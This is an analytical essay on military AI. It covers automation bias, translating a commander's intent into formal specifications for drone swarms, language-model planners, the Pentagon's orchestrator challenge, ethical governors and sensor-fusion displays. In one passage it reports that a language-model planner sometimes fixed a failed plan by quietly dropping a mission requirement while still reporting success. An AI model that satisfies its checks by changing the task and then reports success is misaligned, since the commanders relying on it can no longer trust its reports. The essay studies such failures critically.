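To reduce automation bias, armed forces most often promise training. By October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed an American-led declaration on military AI that calls for it. The West Point results fit the idea that training works, but they don't establish it, because the cadets differed from the civilians in other ways. More of them studied science or engineering, and they took the survey three years later. They were also better at the task. In practice rounds they got 77 per cent right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but isolating the effect of training would require training a randomly chosen half of a group and comparing it with the other half.

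The nine-country survey gives some reason for caution about short courses. If people with middling knowledge rely on AI the most, a brief introduction might bring soldiers to that level and leave them there. The survey can't confirm this, because it compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as they learned. A course that promotes the product could also do harm. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports on a civilian study in which people with a favourable view of AI seemed easier to mislead. Bainbridge advised teaching general strategies, since people can't rehearse faults that no one has foreseen, and using simulators to give them experience of rare events.

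Telling people how reliable the machine is may help those who know how to use the information. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. The young civilians changed theirs almost equally often in both cases. Holbrook's robot told people it could be wrong, and most followed it anyway. These were all general statements about the adviser. None of the three studies tested telling people how doubtful a particular label is, which an operator would want to know.

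Some evidence from outside the military supports forcing a delay, or requiring people to think before they see the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and others in which such measures reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. But in their own study, participants could look at the photograph for as long as they liked and had to commit to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. Delay is likely to help more when new information arrives in the meantime, which is why a short wait might have saved the Tornado. But if the object on the Patriot's screen had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same wait could have killed the crew.

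Checking also takes effort that people could spend on the task itself. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her argument to the remedies specialists usually offer, including training, procedures and better design, each of which can add to the problem it was meant to solve.

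A second reviewer who also catches 30 per cent of the errors, and works independently, would reduce the seven that got past the first reviewer to about five. It would take seven such reviewers in a row to get below one error in the original hundred, and each would also reject some good targets and take time. The gain is smaller if the second reviewer knows that the first has approved, or works from the same label and the same blurred image, because both will then tend to miss the same ambulance. None of these studies tested a second check. At the bridge, the operator would probably learn more by sending an unarmed aircraft low over the two doubtful vehicles than by asking a colleague to look at the same screen.

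## Whether a commander's intent can be put into a form machines carry out

However people and machines share the work, the aircraft need the commander's purpose in a form that software can use. Even an operator who carefully checks every proposed strike will get bad proposals if the software's version of the order is wrong. The commander's order, given in ordinary language, has to be translated into a mission specification, a machine-readable version that sets out its goals, limits, priorities and conditions for stopping. This translation takes several steps, and each can introduce a different kind of error.

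### From a spoken order to a plan

Near the bridge, the translation might go like this:

1. The commander speaks, and software turns the speech into text. If it produces "200 metres" instead of "300", every later step will work correctly on the wrong number.
2. A program sorts the text into goals (no enemy armour across the bridge), limits (no attack within 300 metres of a medical site, a usable bridge), priorities, and a condition for stopping (dawn).
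3. The program rewrites each item in a formal language, in which every term has one exact meaning. "Medical site" becomes a list of coordinates.
4. A checker looks for clauses that contradict each other, and for goals that the aircraft can't reach with the fuel, munitions and time they have.
5. An orchestrator, software that turns one person's order into coordinated tasks for many uncrewed vehicles, divides the work. It might send six unarmed aircraft to watch the road, keep two over the clinics and hold the four armed ones near the bridge.
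6. The software reads the plan back, and the commander accepts or corrects it.
7. When something changes, such as the column leaving the road, the software goes back to an earlier step and plans again.

The read-back does the job that Sherman's letter did for Grant. *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) includes a simple version based on the board game Risk. A player describes a strategy in a chat window, an AI planner proposes a matching plan, and the player accepts it or asks for changes. On the next turn the player can keep the strategy or state a new one. For a read-back to catch errors, the software has to generate it from the specification. If the read-back only repeats "no attacks near medical sites", the commander will agree and won't notice that the list of coordinates omits a clinic that opened yesterday. A map with a circle around each listed site would show the omission.

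*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works through the checking and replanning on a simpler mission. Two trucks must drive to their destinations at the same time, arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least a metre apart. A robotic arm then unloads them. A language model's first plan starts the unloading while the trucks are still moving. The checker catches this error without simulating any motion, because the model has also written a formal rule that a truck must arrive before the arm takes anything off it.

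After the model corrects the sequence, a second program works out the trucks' movements and finds that both would arrive at the same time at the point where their paths cross. The model sends one truck on a detour of about 37 metres, which takes too long at one metre per second. It then gives each truck a 20-metre route and has them use the shared stretch of road at different times, which works. After each failure, the model receives a report of which rule failed and which tasks were involved.

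### The best plan within the limits

In mathematical terms, the planner has to find the most valuable plan among those that break no limit. Call a plan *π*, its value to the mission *V*(*π*), and the amount by which it oversteps limit *j* *g*ⱼ(*π*). The planner's problem is then:

maximise *V*(*π*), subject to *g*ⱼ(*π*) ≤ 0 for every limit *j*

For the bridge, a simple measure of value would be *V* = 100*p* − 2*a*, where *p* is the chance that no enemy armour crosses before dawn and *a* is the number of aircraft the commander expects to lose. There are two hard limits. The bridge must stay usable, and every strike must land at least 300 metres from a medical site (300 − *d* ≤ 0, where *d* is the distance in metres between a medical site and the closest strike). The comparison of four plans below uses invented figures.

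| Plan | Chance that no armour crosses | Aircraft lost | Closest strike to a medical site | Bridge usable | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike the column six kilometres out | 0.90 | 4 | 900 m | Yes | 82 |
| Strike it as it passes a clinic | 0.95 | 2 | 250 m | Yes | 91 |
| Wait and strike on the approach to the bridge | 0.80 | 1 | 600 m | Yes | 78 |
| Destroy the bridge | 1.00 | 0 | 800 m | No | 100 |

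The two plans with the highest value each break a limit, so the planner chooses the early strike. But suppose the commander would give up five points, rather than two, to save an aircraft. The early strike then falls to 70, and waiting, at 75, becomes the best plan. The order didn't mention aircraft losses, so the two-point figure came from whoever wrote the formula.

The formula also leaves out the townspeople, so the aircraft would go on attacking after the last bus had left. To include the purpose, the specification would need something the aircraft can measure, such as the number of buses still waiting in the town square, and a rule for what to do when that number reaches zero. Even then, the count would only approximate whether the townspeople had left, since some may be leaving on foot.

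A hard limit in the formula can still be broken in practice. A munition that an aircraft aims 310 metres from a clinic may land only 290 metres from it. The specification therefore needs either a safety margin or a largest acceptable chance of breaking the limit, and the commander's paragraph gives neither.

### What the order leaves unsaid

Suppose three armoured vehicles stop beside a clinic two kilometres from the bridge. The aircraft can't attack them there. The crews switch off their engines and wait, perhaps because they have worked out the rule. Fifteen minutes before dawn they start for the bridge, a four-minute drive at 30 kilometres an hour.

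The specification permits an attack as soon as the vehicles are 300 metres from the clinic, even if staff and patients are driving out along the same road. A lieutenant who saw the vehicles stop would probably have told the commander hours earlier, and the commander could have put soldiers with anti-tank weapons at the bridge. The specification would not make the aircraft report the problem, because no limit has been broken and no armour has crossed.

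There may also be no plan that both stops the armour and respects the limit, for example if medical sites lie close to the whole of the last stretch of road. The planner will then return the best plan that the limits allow, which may be to let the tanks cross. That could well be the right choice, but the commander ought to make it knowingly. A formal specification has an advantage over a spoken order here, because a checker can test the limits against a map before take-off and report that the aircraft can't defend the last 800 metres.

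Many of the other gaps are in the meanings of words. The commander didn't say whether a moving ambulance is a medical site, whether a school full of wounded people is one, or whether a truck towing a gun counts as armour. The software's definitions settle these questions, usually without anyone noticing. If "medical site" is defined as a list of coordinates, the rule doesn't protect a moving ambulance, even though nobody decided to exclude it.

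Designers can add a default of holding fire and reporting when events fall outside the order, but it would not apply to the three vehicles beside the clinic, because they fit the specification. They are armour within 300 metres of a medical site, and the correct action is to wait.

### Plays, planning languages and language models

Engineers have tried to avoid misunderstandings by limiting what the commander can order. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who studied how people work with automation, proposed in 2007 that operators direct machines the way a coach directs a team, by calling "plays". A play is a routine that designers have programmed and tested beforehand. The operator calls it by name and fills in a few details. Near the bridge, a play called "watch the road" might need only two points on a map, a height and a finishing time.

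Corbett makes a similar proposal in his article for the Modern War Institute. He argues that the key tasks are the part of a commander's intent that converts most easily into machine inputs, because they are discrete and well defined. In his fictional example, jamming cuts reconnaissance drones off from their operators, and they fall back on key tasks that the unit programmed before launch. They fly to a series of areas in order, compare what their cameras pick up with a list of enemy systems, and work out the position of any match. They then fly back towards the operator until the link returns and they can send the position. The scheme is practical because the drones don't need to know why the commander wants those systems found, but this also means they would keep searching after the commander's reason no longer applied.

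Users can state goals in a formal planning language. The best known is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, explain that a PDDL problem has two files. One lists the kinds of object in the world and the available actions, with the conditions each action needs and its effects. The other gives the starting situation and the goal. A planning program then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal.

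In its classical form, this kind of planning assumes that nothing changes unless the planner changes it, that every action has a predictable result, and that the planner has complete information. An enemy column at night breaks all of these assumptions. Dai and colleagues use signal temporal logic instead, which can express times and distances. The rule about medical sites would look roughly like this:

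□(*strike* → *d* ≥ 300)

The box means "always", so the line requires every strike, at all times, to be at least 300 metres from the nearest medical site. A checker can apply such a rule exactly, but few commanders could write one, and even fewer would want to when tired.

Language models could remove that difficulty. The commander speaks in ordinary language, a model writes the formal version, and a conventional checker examines it.

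| Method | How the commander gives the order | What it does well | Where it fails at the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays | Calls a named routine and fills in details | Designers can test each routine beforehand | No one has written a play for armour beside a clinic |
| Planning languages | A specialist writes the goal and limits | The meaning is exact, and a program can search for a plan | The specialist must be present, and the model of the world must include the clinic |
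| Language model and checker | Speaks or types normally | The commander needs no special training | The model may write a consistent specification of the wrong order |

The failure in the last row is hard to remove. A checker can compare the plan with the formal rules, and both with the physics of the aircraft, but not with what the commander meant. In Dai and colleagues' system the same model writes both the plan and the rules, so if it misreads the order the same way twice, the two will agree. Their checker marks each rule as true, false or unknown. To avoid false alarms, it rejects only rules that are certainly false, so doubtful cases get through. Before it works out any movements, it marks nearly every rule with a deadline as unknown, and it would do the same with "until dawn".

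### Tests on games, trucks and household robots

The evidence on translating a commander's intent into a form machines can carry out comes from games and simulations, where mistakes do little harm and researchers can know the right answer. No one has published a test of this kind of translation in combat.

Balyo and colleagues tested the narrowest part of the task, translating a stated goal into a formal planning language. They asked six language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to translate 90 plain-English goals into PDDL. Employees of Filuta AI, the planning company where the three researchers work, wrote the goals for video game testing and standard planning problems. More than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL. All six models scored above 92 per cent, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 96. The models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do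 better.

Half of the goals, 45 in all, couldn't be expressed, and the correct response was to say so. "Destroy enemy's base within 30 minutes" was impossible because the model of the game had no clock. Each of the six models still wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45. This mistake would be dangerous in an order. If the planner near the bridge had no clock either, a translator might turn "keep armour off the bridge until dawn" into "keep armour off the bridge", and the result would look complete. The models made many more such errors before the researchers added examples to their instructions showing why a goal might be impossible to express. They were also less accurate when given a long description of the starting situation, and a real operation near the bridge would need one.

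*A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues, 2022) addresses intent more directly, also using Risk. Each player saw where two opponents had put their troops, placed 14 of their own, and rated six goals, such as fighting battles, from −100 to 100. The player then chose up to eight constraints, such as holding a particular continent, and described the strategy in writing. The researchers collected 1,053 descriptions from 230 people. They trained a small language model to infer the goals and constraints from a description and the troop positions, and compared it with GPT-3.5 and with 114 people who had read a tutorial.

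| Reader | Goals right, out of 6 | Constraints right, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The trained model beat the people, but it still got fewer than half of the goals right. The goal scale had five bands, so picking bands at random would have got 1.2 right on average. Every reader identified limits more accurately than priorities. Tambwekar and colleagues suggest this is because players used the scale differently, so one player's 60 could be another's 90. If so, no translator could have recovered all the missing information, because some of it was never in the text. This is a good argument for asking the commander to choose between concrete plans, such as the early strike with four aircraft lost and the late one with one lost, instead of inferring a weight from a paragraph.

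The result doesn't show that software understands a commander better than a staff officer does. The human readers were paid strangers who spent about 21 minutes on the task, whereas Moltke's officers had spent years learning to predict one another. The players filled in the form before writing their descriptions, so they probably borrowed its vocabulary, which would have made translation easier than usual. The model tested, GPT-3.5, is several generations old.

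Dai and colleagues tested the whole sequence from plain-language mission to simulated movement. They built seven scenes, including an earthquake rescue with a crane, a robot dog, an ambulance and a drone, and wrote four missions of increasing difficulty for each. They ran each mission five times with GPT-5, for 140 runs in total. The system produced a workable plan that met the mission's requirements in 87.9 per cent of runs. The success rate was about 97 per cent on the two easier missions in each scene and between 77 and 80 per cent on the two harder ones.

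Much of the success came from checking and repair, as the researchers found when they switched parts of the system off.

| Version, with GPT-5 | Missions carried out correctly |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 87.9% |
| No early check of the plan against the model's own rules | 73.6% |
| Model learns that the plan failed, but not why | 63.6% |
| No replanning after a failure | 54.3% |

The software reported success in 91.4 per cent of the 140 runs, but in five of those successes the plan passed every automatic check and still didn't match the mission. Dai and colleagues describe one way this happens. After a report that the two trucks would collide, a model sometimes had them drive one after the other. The new plan was safe and feasible, but it dropped the mission's requirement that they drive in parallel. Near the bridge, an order to watch the column and the clinic at the same time could similarly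 become an order to watch first one and then the other.

A commander could catch this if the software read back every revised plan. That isn't possible during the twelve minutes without a radio link, so the designers would have to decide beforehand which clauses a repair may change. Replanning also takes time. Successful runs with GPT-5 averaged 314 seconds, long enough for a column moving at 30 kilometres an hour to cover about 2.6 kilometres.

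A plan that works in one simplified world may fail in another. Dai and colleagues also ran an older planner, which searches for routes on a grid, on two household scenes. With GPT-5, it reported success in 85 per cent of runs on one scene and 95 per cent on the other, yet none of its plans worked in the household simulator because converting grid routes into the simulator's actions failed. The researchers devised the conversion themselves, so the test may be unfair to the older planner. But any system for the bridge would need a similar conversion, from a simulator to real aircraft in wind and darkness.

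### Ten clauses in one order

Software that translates most single clauses correctly can still get many whole orders wrong. If an order has ten clauses, the software translates each correctly 95 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that the whole order is correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. To get nine orders in ten fully right, the software would need to translate each clause correctly about 99 per cent of the time.

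Errors probably aren't independent. If one misunderstanding, such as confusing two bridges, makes several clauses wrong together, the mistakes fall in fewer orders and more orders are fully correct. However the errors are distributed, if each of an order's ten clauses has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that the whole order is correct must lie between 50 and 95 per cent.

Read-back helps if the commander pays attention. A commander who catches half of the wrong clauses raises the chance of a fully correct order from 60 to about 78 per cent, and one who catches four in five raises it to about 90. A commander who mostly approves what the machine proposes will gain much less. A sensible read-back would put the limits on force first and ask the commander to confirm each one separately, because an error in the 300-metre rule could kill patients, while an error in the spacing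 of the unarmed aircraft may waste some battery life.

### The Pentagon's orchestrator challenge

On 13 January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a challenge with up to $100 million in prizes for an orchestrator that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into machine actions. It runs the challenge with the U.S. Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led that group, wanted people to give orders in plain language that covers "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", which is close to a list of the parts of a mission specification. Companies had until 25 January to apply. The challenge has increasingly difficult rounds, and a company that can't complete one drops out.

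The Pentagon had tried groups of uncrewed vehicles before, but with much simpler orders. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes a Navy project in which about a dozen autonomous boats performed very simple manoeuvres, and another in which the vehicles followed choreographed manoeuvres. The warfare group grew out of Replicator, which was meant to buy thousands of small drones quickly but missed its delivery goal.

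Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* includes sample orders from the guidance for companies. One tells five craft to form a diagonal line, which is effectively a play. Another tells the vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait for new tasks "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". That order is short, but it needs a definition of a threat, and saving battery may conflict with keeping a camera on the line. It also doesn't specify what the vehicles should do once the threat has crossed.

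The guidance requires the orchestrator to work with intermittent communications, and perhaps eventually with no connection to outside computers. The display must also show operators how much contact they have, "preventing false assumptions of control". During the radio failure near the bridge, a display that still showed twelve aircraft in their last known positions, with their last orders beside them, could make the operator believe that a command to hold fire had got through.

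Later rounds go beyond moving vehicles. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, describes a first phase with software alone, then tests on real vehicles, then sharing information about targets, and finally a stage the Pentagon calls "launch to termination". Two of the winning bids included an open model from OpenAI. According to people who knew of the plans, the model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm or choosing targets. Some defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should be limited to that role.

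The limit is clear for an order such as "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", one of the Pentagon's examples (a USV is an uncrewed boat). It is much less clear for "keep enemy armour off the bridge". A model that turns that sentence into instructions for twelve aircraft has to choose where they wait, what counts as armour and how much risk to accept. The more a commander relies on intent, the more of these choices the model makes.

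At the far end of that range, a model can replace the commander. In *Tactical Decision for Multi–UGV Confrontation with a Vision–Language Model–Based Commander*, Wang, Wu and Chen (2025) simulated fights between two equal teams of ground vehicles. One model turns an overhead picture into a description of the battle, and a second gives each vehicle an action, such as attack, retreat or lure, and a place to go. The researchers report that the system won more than 80 per cent of its fights against other methods. No person tells the system what the fight is for. It was trained on the choices of a rule-based program, whose rules include attacking any enemy within range and in view. The goal of eliminating the other team is easy to put into a form a machine can carry out, and the arena contains only vehicles and obstacles, with nothing such as an ambulance to protect.

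Technology companies have set different limits on their involvement. Google passed the first selection and then withdrew. According to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*, which relays another Bloomberg report, it withdrew after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources. The South Korean news site Newspim reports that Google withdrew on 11 February and that Anthropic had also applied, without success. Anthropic reportedly thought its bid was compatible with its objection to fully autonomous weapons.

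The competition was due to last six months. On 19 November, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that the programme had "advanced" but gave no scores. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the results will become public when the challenge ends. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload and worked with different kinds of vehicle. Neither criterion would show how often the software misread an order.

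Manufacturers' descriptions don't fill that gap. NextGen Defense describes Fury, an orchestrator from the American company Scout AI that checks a mission plan, assigns roles to air and ground vehicles, follows their progress and adjusts their tasks. Those are most of the right steps, but anyone deciding whether to trust Fury near the bridge would need to know how often the plan it checks is the one the commander wanted.

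### Ethical rules and models of a person's judgement

The specification for the bridge contains one ethical rule, the 300-metre limit. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to build many more into autonomous robots. With U.S. Army funding, he designed an "ethical governor", which he described in his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. The governor, named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed, sits between the weapon and the software that proposes an attack, and it can block the attack.

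The governor applies two kinds of rule. Prohibitions come from the law of war, and violating even one is enough to stop an attack. Obligations come from the mission orders, and at least one must require the attack before it can go ahead. If an attack passes both tests, the governor searches for the weapon and firing position that achieve the aim with the least harm to civilians. In terms of the bridge formula, the prohibitions are hard limits, and the last step is a search for the best plan within them.

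Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in simulation. One scenario resembled an episode in Afghanistan in 2006, when American forces did not fire on Taliban fighters who had gathered for a funeral. The simulated aircraft found enemy fighters in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack. The test showed that software can apply a prohibition reliably when it has the relevant facts, but not that an aircraft could establish those facts. The simulation supplied them, including the fact that the place was a cemetery.

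Some rules also require judgement. The law of war forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and a person has to decide how much harm is excessive.

In the Moment, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA announced in 2022, starts from the fact that experts disagree about such questions. Its researchers study medical triage, in which medics with too few supplies must choose whom to treat first. There is often no agreed right answer, so the researchers can't score software by its accuracy. Instead, they try to measure how a particular person decides, such as how much weight that person gives to fairness, and tune the software to decide similarly. They also study whether people are more willing to hand decisions to software that decides as they would.

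In a 2024 study from this work, *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Brian Hu and colleagues used 62 triage scenarios covering six such traits. They found that written instructions could push language models towards one way of deciding or another. This suggests that a commander's priorities might one day reach a machine through a record of that commander's choices, which would avoid the problem that one person's 60 is another's 90. But the scenarios were short texts about casualties, with the options already listed. A useful record would also need many similar choices, and few commanders will have faced a case such as tanks beside a clinic twenty times.

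Copying a person's judgement also copies its faults. Two experienced commanders might disagree about how long to let the armour wait beside the clinic before moving soldiers from the evacuation to guard the bridge. Even if software matched one of them perfectly, what happened to the townspeople that night would depend on whose choices it had learned from.

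## Whether an operator can read fused sensor data well enough to decide

An aircraft can carry out a perfectly translated order against the wrong vehicle. The order covers enemy armour, but sensors and software determine which of the seven vehicles count as armour. The operator may be many kilometres away and see the road only on a screen. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, notes that such a screen gives the operator a chance to step in when the situation on the ground no longer matches the plan. The operator is unlikely to use that chance if the screen doesn't make it clear that something is wrong.

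### How software builds the fused picture

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is where. It starts with detection, in which software reports an object when a sensor's signal rises above a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the software also reports cattle and warm rocks, and if it is too high, the software misses a tank under trees. Engineers usually choose the threshold long before the mission.

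The software then has to work out which detections belong to the same vehicle. Suppose the vehicles drive 50 metres apart at 30 kilometres an hour, and the camera points elsewhere for ten seconds. Each vehicle moves about 83 metres in that time, so the detection closest to a vehicle's old position comes from the vehicle two places behind it. To avoid this mistake, the software predicts where each vehicle should be and looks for a detection near that point. This works while the column keeps a steady speed. If one vehicle brakes and another overtakes, two tracks can swap, and the label "possible ambulance" may end up on an armoured car.

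Once the software has matched the detections, it combines them, giving more weight to the more precise sensor. If a radar is typically wrong by 10 metres and a camera by 20, the radar's position gets four times the weight, and the combined estimate is typically wrong by about 9 metres. The usual method, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, alternates between predicting a position and correcting it with the next measurement.

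The software then classifies each object by comparing it with patterns learned from labelled examples and giving a score to each type of vehicle it can recognise. Finally, the display shows the result as a symbol, a label and perhaps a percentage, reducing thousands of measurements to seven symbols on a map. Some compression is unavoidable because no operator could watch the raw output of twelve aircraft.

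### The arithmetic of two sensors

Suppose one vehicle in ten on the road is armour. A camera classifier flags 90 per cent of armour and, by mistake, 5 per cent of other vehicles. Of 1,000 vehicles, 100 are armour and the camera flags 90 of them. It also flags 45 of the other 900. So 90 of the 135 flagged vehicles are armour, or 67 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

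*P*(armour | alert) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.67

A classifier that detects nine in ten tanks is therefore wrong about one in three of the vehicles it flags, because other vehicles are much more common than tanks.

If an added infrared sensor flags 80 per cent of armour and 10 per cent of other vehicles, and its mistakes are unrelated to the camera's, it will flag 72 of the 90 armoured vehicles the camera flagged and four or five of the 45 others. The chance that a vehicle flagged by both sensors is armour then rises to 94 per cent.

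The improvement depends on that independence. Both classifiers may have learned from vehicles at the same training ground, and both may mistake a lorry with a long load for armour. In the extreme case, the infrared sensor flags exactly the vehicles that the camera flagged. Its alert then adds no information, and the probability that a flagged vehicle is armour is still 67 per cent, but software that assumes independence will display 94 per cent. The operator would expect one flagged vehicle in 17 to be something other than armour, when the real rate is one in three.

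| Evidence | Chance that the vehicle is armour |
|---|---|
| None yet | 10% |
| Camera alert | 67% |
| Both alerts, independent mistakes | 94% |
| Both alerts, infrared repeats half of the camera's false alarms | 76% |
| Both alerts, infrared repeats every camera alert | 67% |
| Camera alert, but no infrared alert, independent mistakes | 31% |
| Both alerts, independent mistakes, but only one vehicle in 100 is armour | 59% |

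The last row matters during an evacuation, when buses and cars fill the road and armour makes up a smaller share of the traffic. The same pair of alerts is then less likely to mean that a vehicle is armoured. A display that still assumes the afternoon's share of one in ten will overstate that probability all night.

These differences can change the decision. A commander who considers destroying an ambulance nine times as bad as letting one armoured vehicle through would hold fire if the chance of an ambulance was above 10 per cent. If every vehicle wrongly flagged as armour were an ambulance, that commander would fire when the two sensors were independent and hold fire when they shared a fault. The operator would see 94 per cent in both cases, so the decision would depend on an assumption in the code.

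Even a correct percentage is easy to misread. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that students reasoned correctly on problems of this kind in 16 per cent of cases when the figures were percentages and in 46 per cent when they were counts, such as 90 out of 100. "One in 17 of these is not armour" may therefore work better on a screen than "94 per cent". But the students worked on paper, without the pressure of an approaching column, and even with counts they reasoned correctly in fewer than half of cases.

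### What the fused picture leaves out

A single label usually doesn't show which sensor saw what. "Armour, 94 per cent" may come from two aircraft on opposite sides of the road, or from one aircraft whose report reached the display twice. Double counting is a known hazard in networks. It can happen when one aircraft passes its estimate to another, which combines it with its own and sends the result back. If the first aircraft's software treats that result as new evidence, confidence rises even though no sensor has observed the vehicle again. Engineers can use cautious methods to combine estimates whose overlap is unknown, but these understate confidence when the sources are independent.

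The display can also fail to show how old the data is. Between detections, software commonly moves a vehicle's symbol along the road at the vehicle's last known speed, so a smoothly moving symbol may be only a prediction. A minute after the last detection, a vehicle in the column could have driven another 500 metres or stopped beside a clinic.

When software combines sensor readings into one number, the operator can't see whether the sensors disagreed. In the table, a vehicle that the camera flags and the infrared sensor doesn't has a 31 per cent chance of being armour. The disagreement is a clue that the vehicle may be a decoy, since an inflatable one looks like a tank to a camera but has no hot engine. Another vehicle might get the same 31 per cent because dust hid it from both sensors, in which case the operator could wait for the dust to clear.

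Objects unlike anything in the training data cause a different problem. If a classifier's only labels are armour, truck and ambulance, and its scores for them must add up to 100 per cent, it will give one of those labels to a bus with mattresses tied over its windows, possibly with a high score. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but that image-recognition networks identified as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence. Adding an "unknown" category and tests for unusual inputs helps, but an object can be unfamiliar in ways the tests don't cover.

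### What a correct label can't settle

Suppose the software correctly labels a vehicle as a tracked armoured carrier. Several armies use such carriers as ambulances. The vehicle may also be carrying wounded soldiers without displaying a red cross, or its crew may have abandoned it. An operator can't tell any of this from the vehicle type alone. Better cameras might show stretchers going in, but somebody would still have to decide what that meant.

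Surrender depends on both what people are doing and what they intend. A classifier could learn to recognise raised hands or a white cloth, but it would also have to distinguish a crew giving up from a crew waving to another vehicle. The picture might have to be only seconds old to be useful.

The label also can't show whether the attack is worthwhile. If the last bus has left, destroying a correctly identified tank may do nothing for the evacuation. The legal test of proportionality concerns expected harm and military advantage, which depend on more than the type of vehicle. An operator may read "94 per cent" beside a symbol as confidence in the strike, although it measures only confidence in the identification.

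### Situation awareness and the Vincennes

The operator needs situation awareness, which Mica Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) divides into three levels. People have to perceive what is around them, understand what it means for their task, and project what will happen next. Near the bridge, the operator might see seven symbols, understand that two could be ambulances, and expect the column to reach a clinic in four minutes.

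Endsley measures situation awareness by freezing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking people where things were, what they meant and what was about to happen. In a 1996 study of aviation incident reports, Debra Jones and Endsley found that about three quarters of errors in situation awareness were failures of perception, in which people missed or misread information or never received it. Fusion can help by bringing scattered readings together, but an operator who sees only the final label may not have enough information to understand why it is doubtful.

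Some researchers distrust the concept of situation awareness. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that citing "loss of situation awareness" can restate that someone made a mistake without explaining why. A useful explanation has to identify what information people lacked or misread and what about the work made this likely.

Much of that detail is known in the case of the American cruiser Vincennes, which carried Aegis, an advanced combat system that tracked aircraft by radar. On 3 July 1988, while the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

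The U.S. Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the data Aegis had recorded that the airliner was climbing steadily and had reached about 12,000 feet by the time the ship fired. But crew members had reported an aircraft descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. One had also reported a military identification signal. The airliner wasn't sending one, and his equipment was probably still picking up replies from the airfield. The investigators thought that stress had played a large part in these errors, as had the crew's unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack they expected.

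The display made this easier. The large screens showed where the aircraft was, but the crew had to read its altitude from a small separate display. That display gave the altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so a sailor had to remember earlier readings and compare them during a gunfight.

Track matching may also have contributed. The Vincennes and a nearby frigate had each given the airliner a track number. When the system merged the two tracks, it dropped the number the Vincennes crew had been using and later gave it to a different aircraft. Somebody may have looked up the old number and read the altitude of that other aircraft, which was descending. This would explain the false reports, but nobody has proved it.

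In the Patriot shootings of 2003, the software's label was wrong and the crew had little information to check it against. The crew of the Vincennes misread altitude data that were correct. More automation might have saved the airliner, for example an arrow beside the altitude or an alert that the reported descent contradicted the radar. The Vincennes case therefore supports displaying trends, since the most important fact about the airliner was whether it was climbing or descending, but it does not support trusting people over sensors in general.

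### Showing the machine's reasons

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), by Jessie Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, applies Endsley's levels to machines that recommend or take actions. It specifies what such a machine should show so that a person can understand what it is doing.

| Level | What the operator has to do | What the machine should show | Near the bridge |
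|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceive | Its current state, goal and action | Tracking a vehicle labelled as possible armour; last seen eight seconds ago |
| 2 | Understand | Its reasons and the limits it works within | The camera flagged it, the infrared sensor didn't; a clinic is 340 metres away |
| 3 | Project | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | Should reach the bridge in six minutes; about two chances in three that it isn't armour |

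The last column would restore much of what fusion removes, but it would give the operator six or seven facts about each of the seven vehicles instead of one label. According to Puscas, displays that explain an AI system's conclusions can add complexity that compromises human control.

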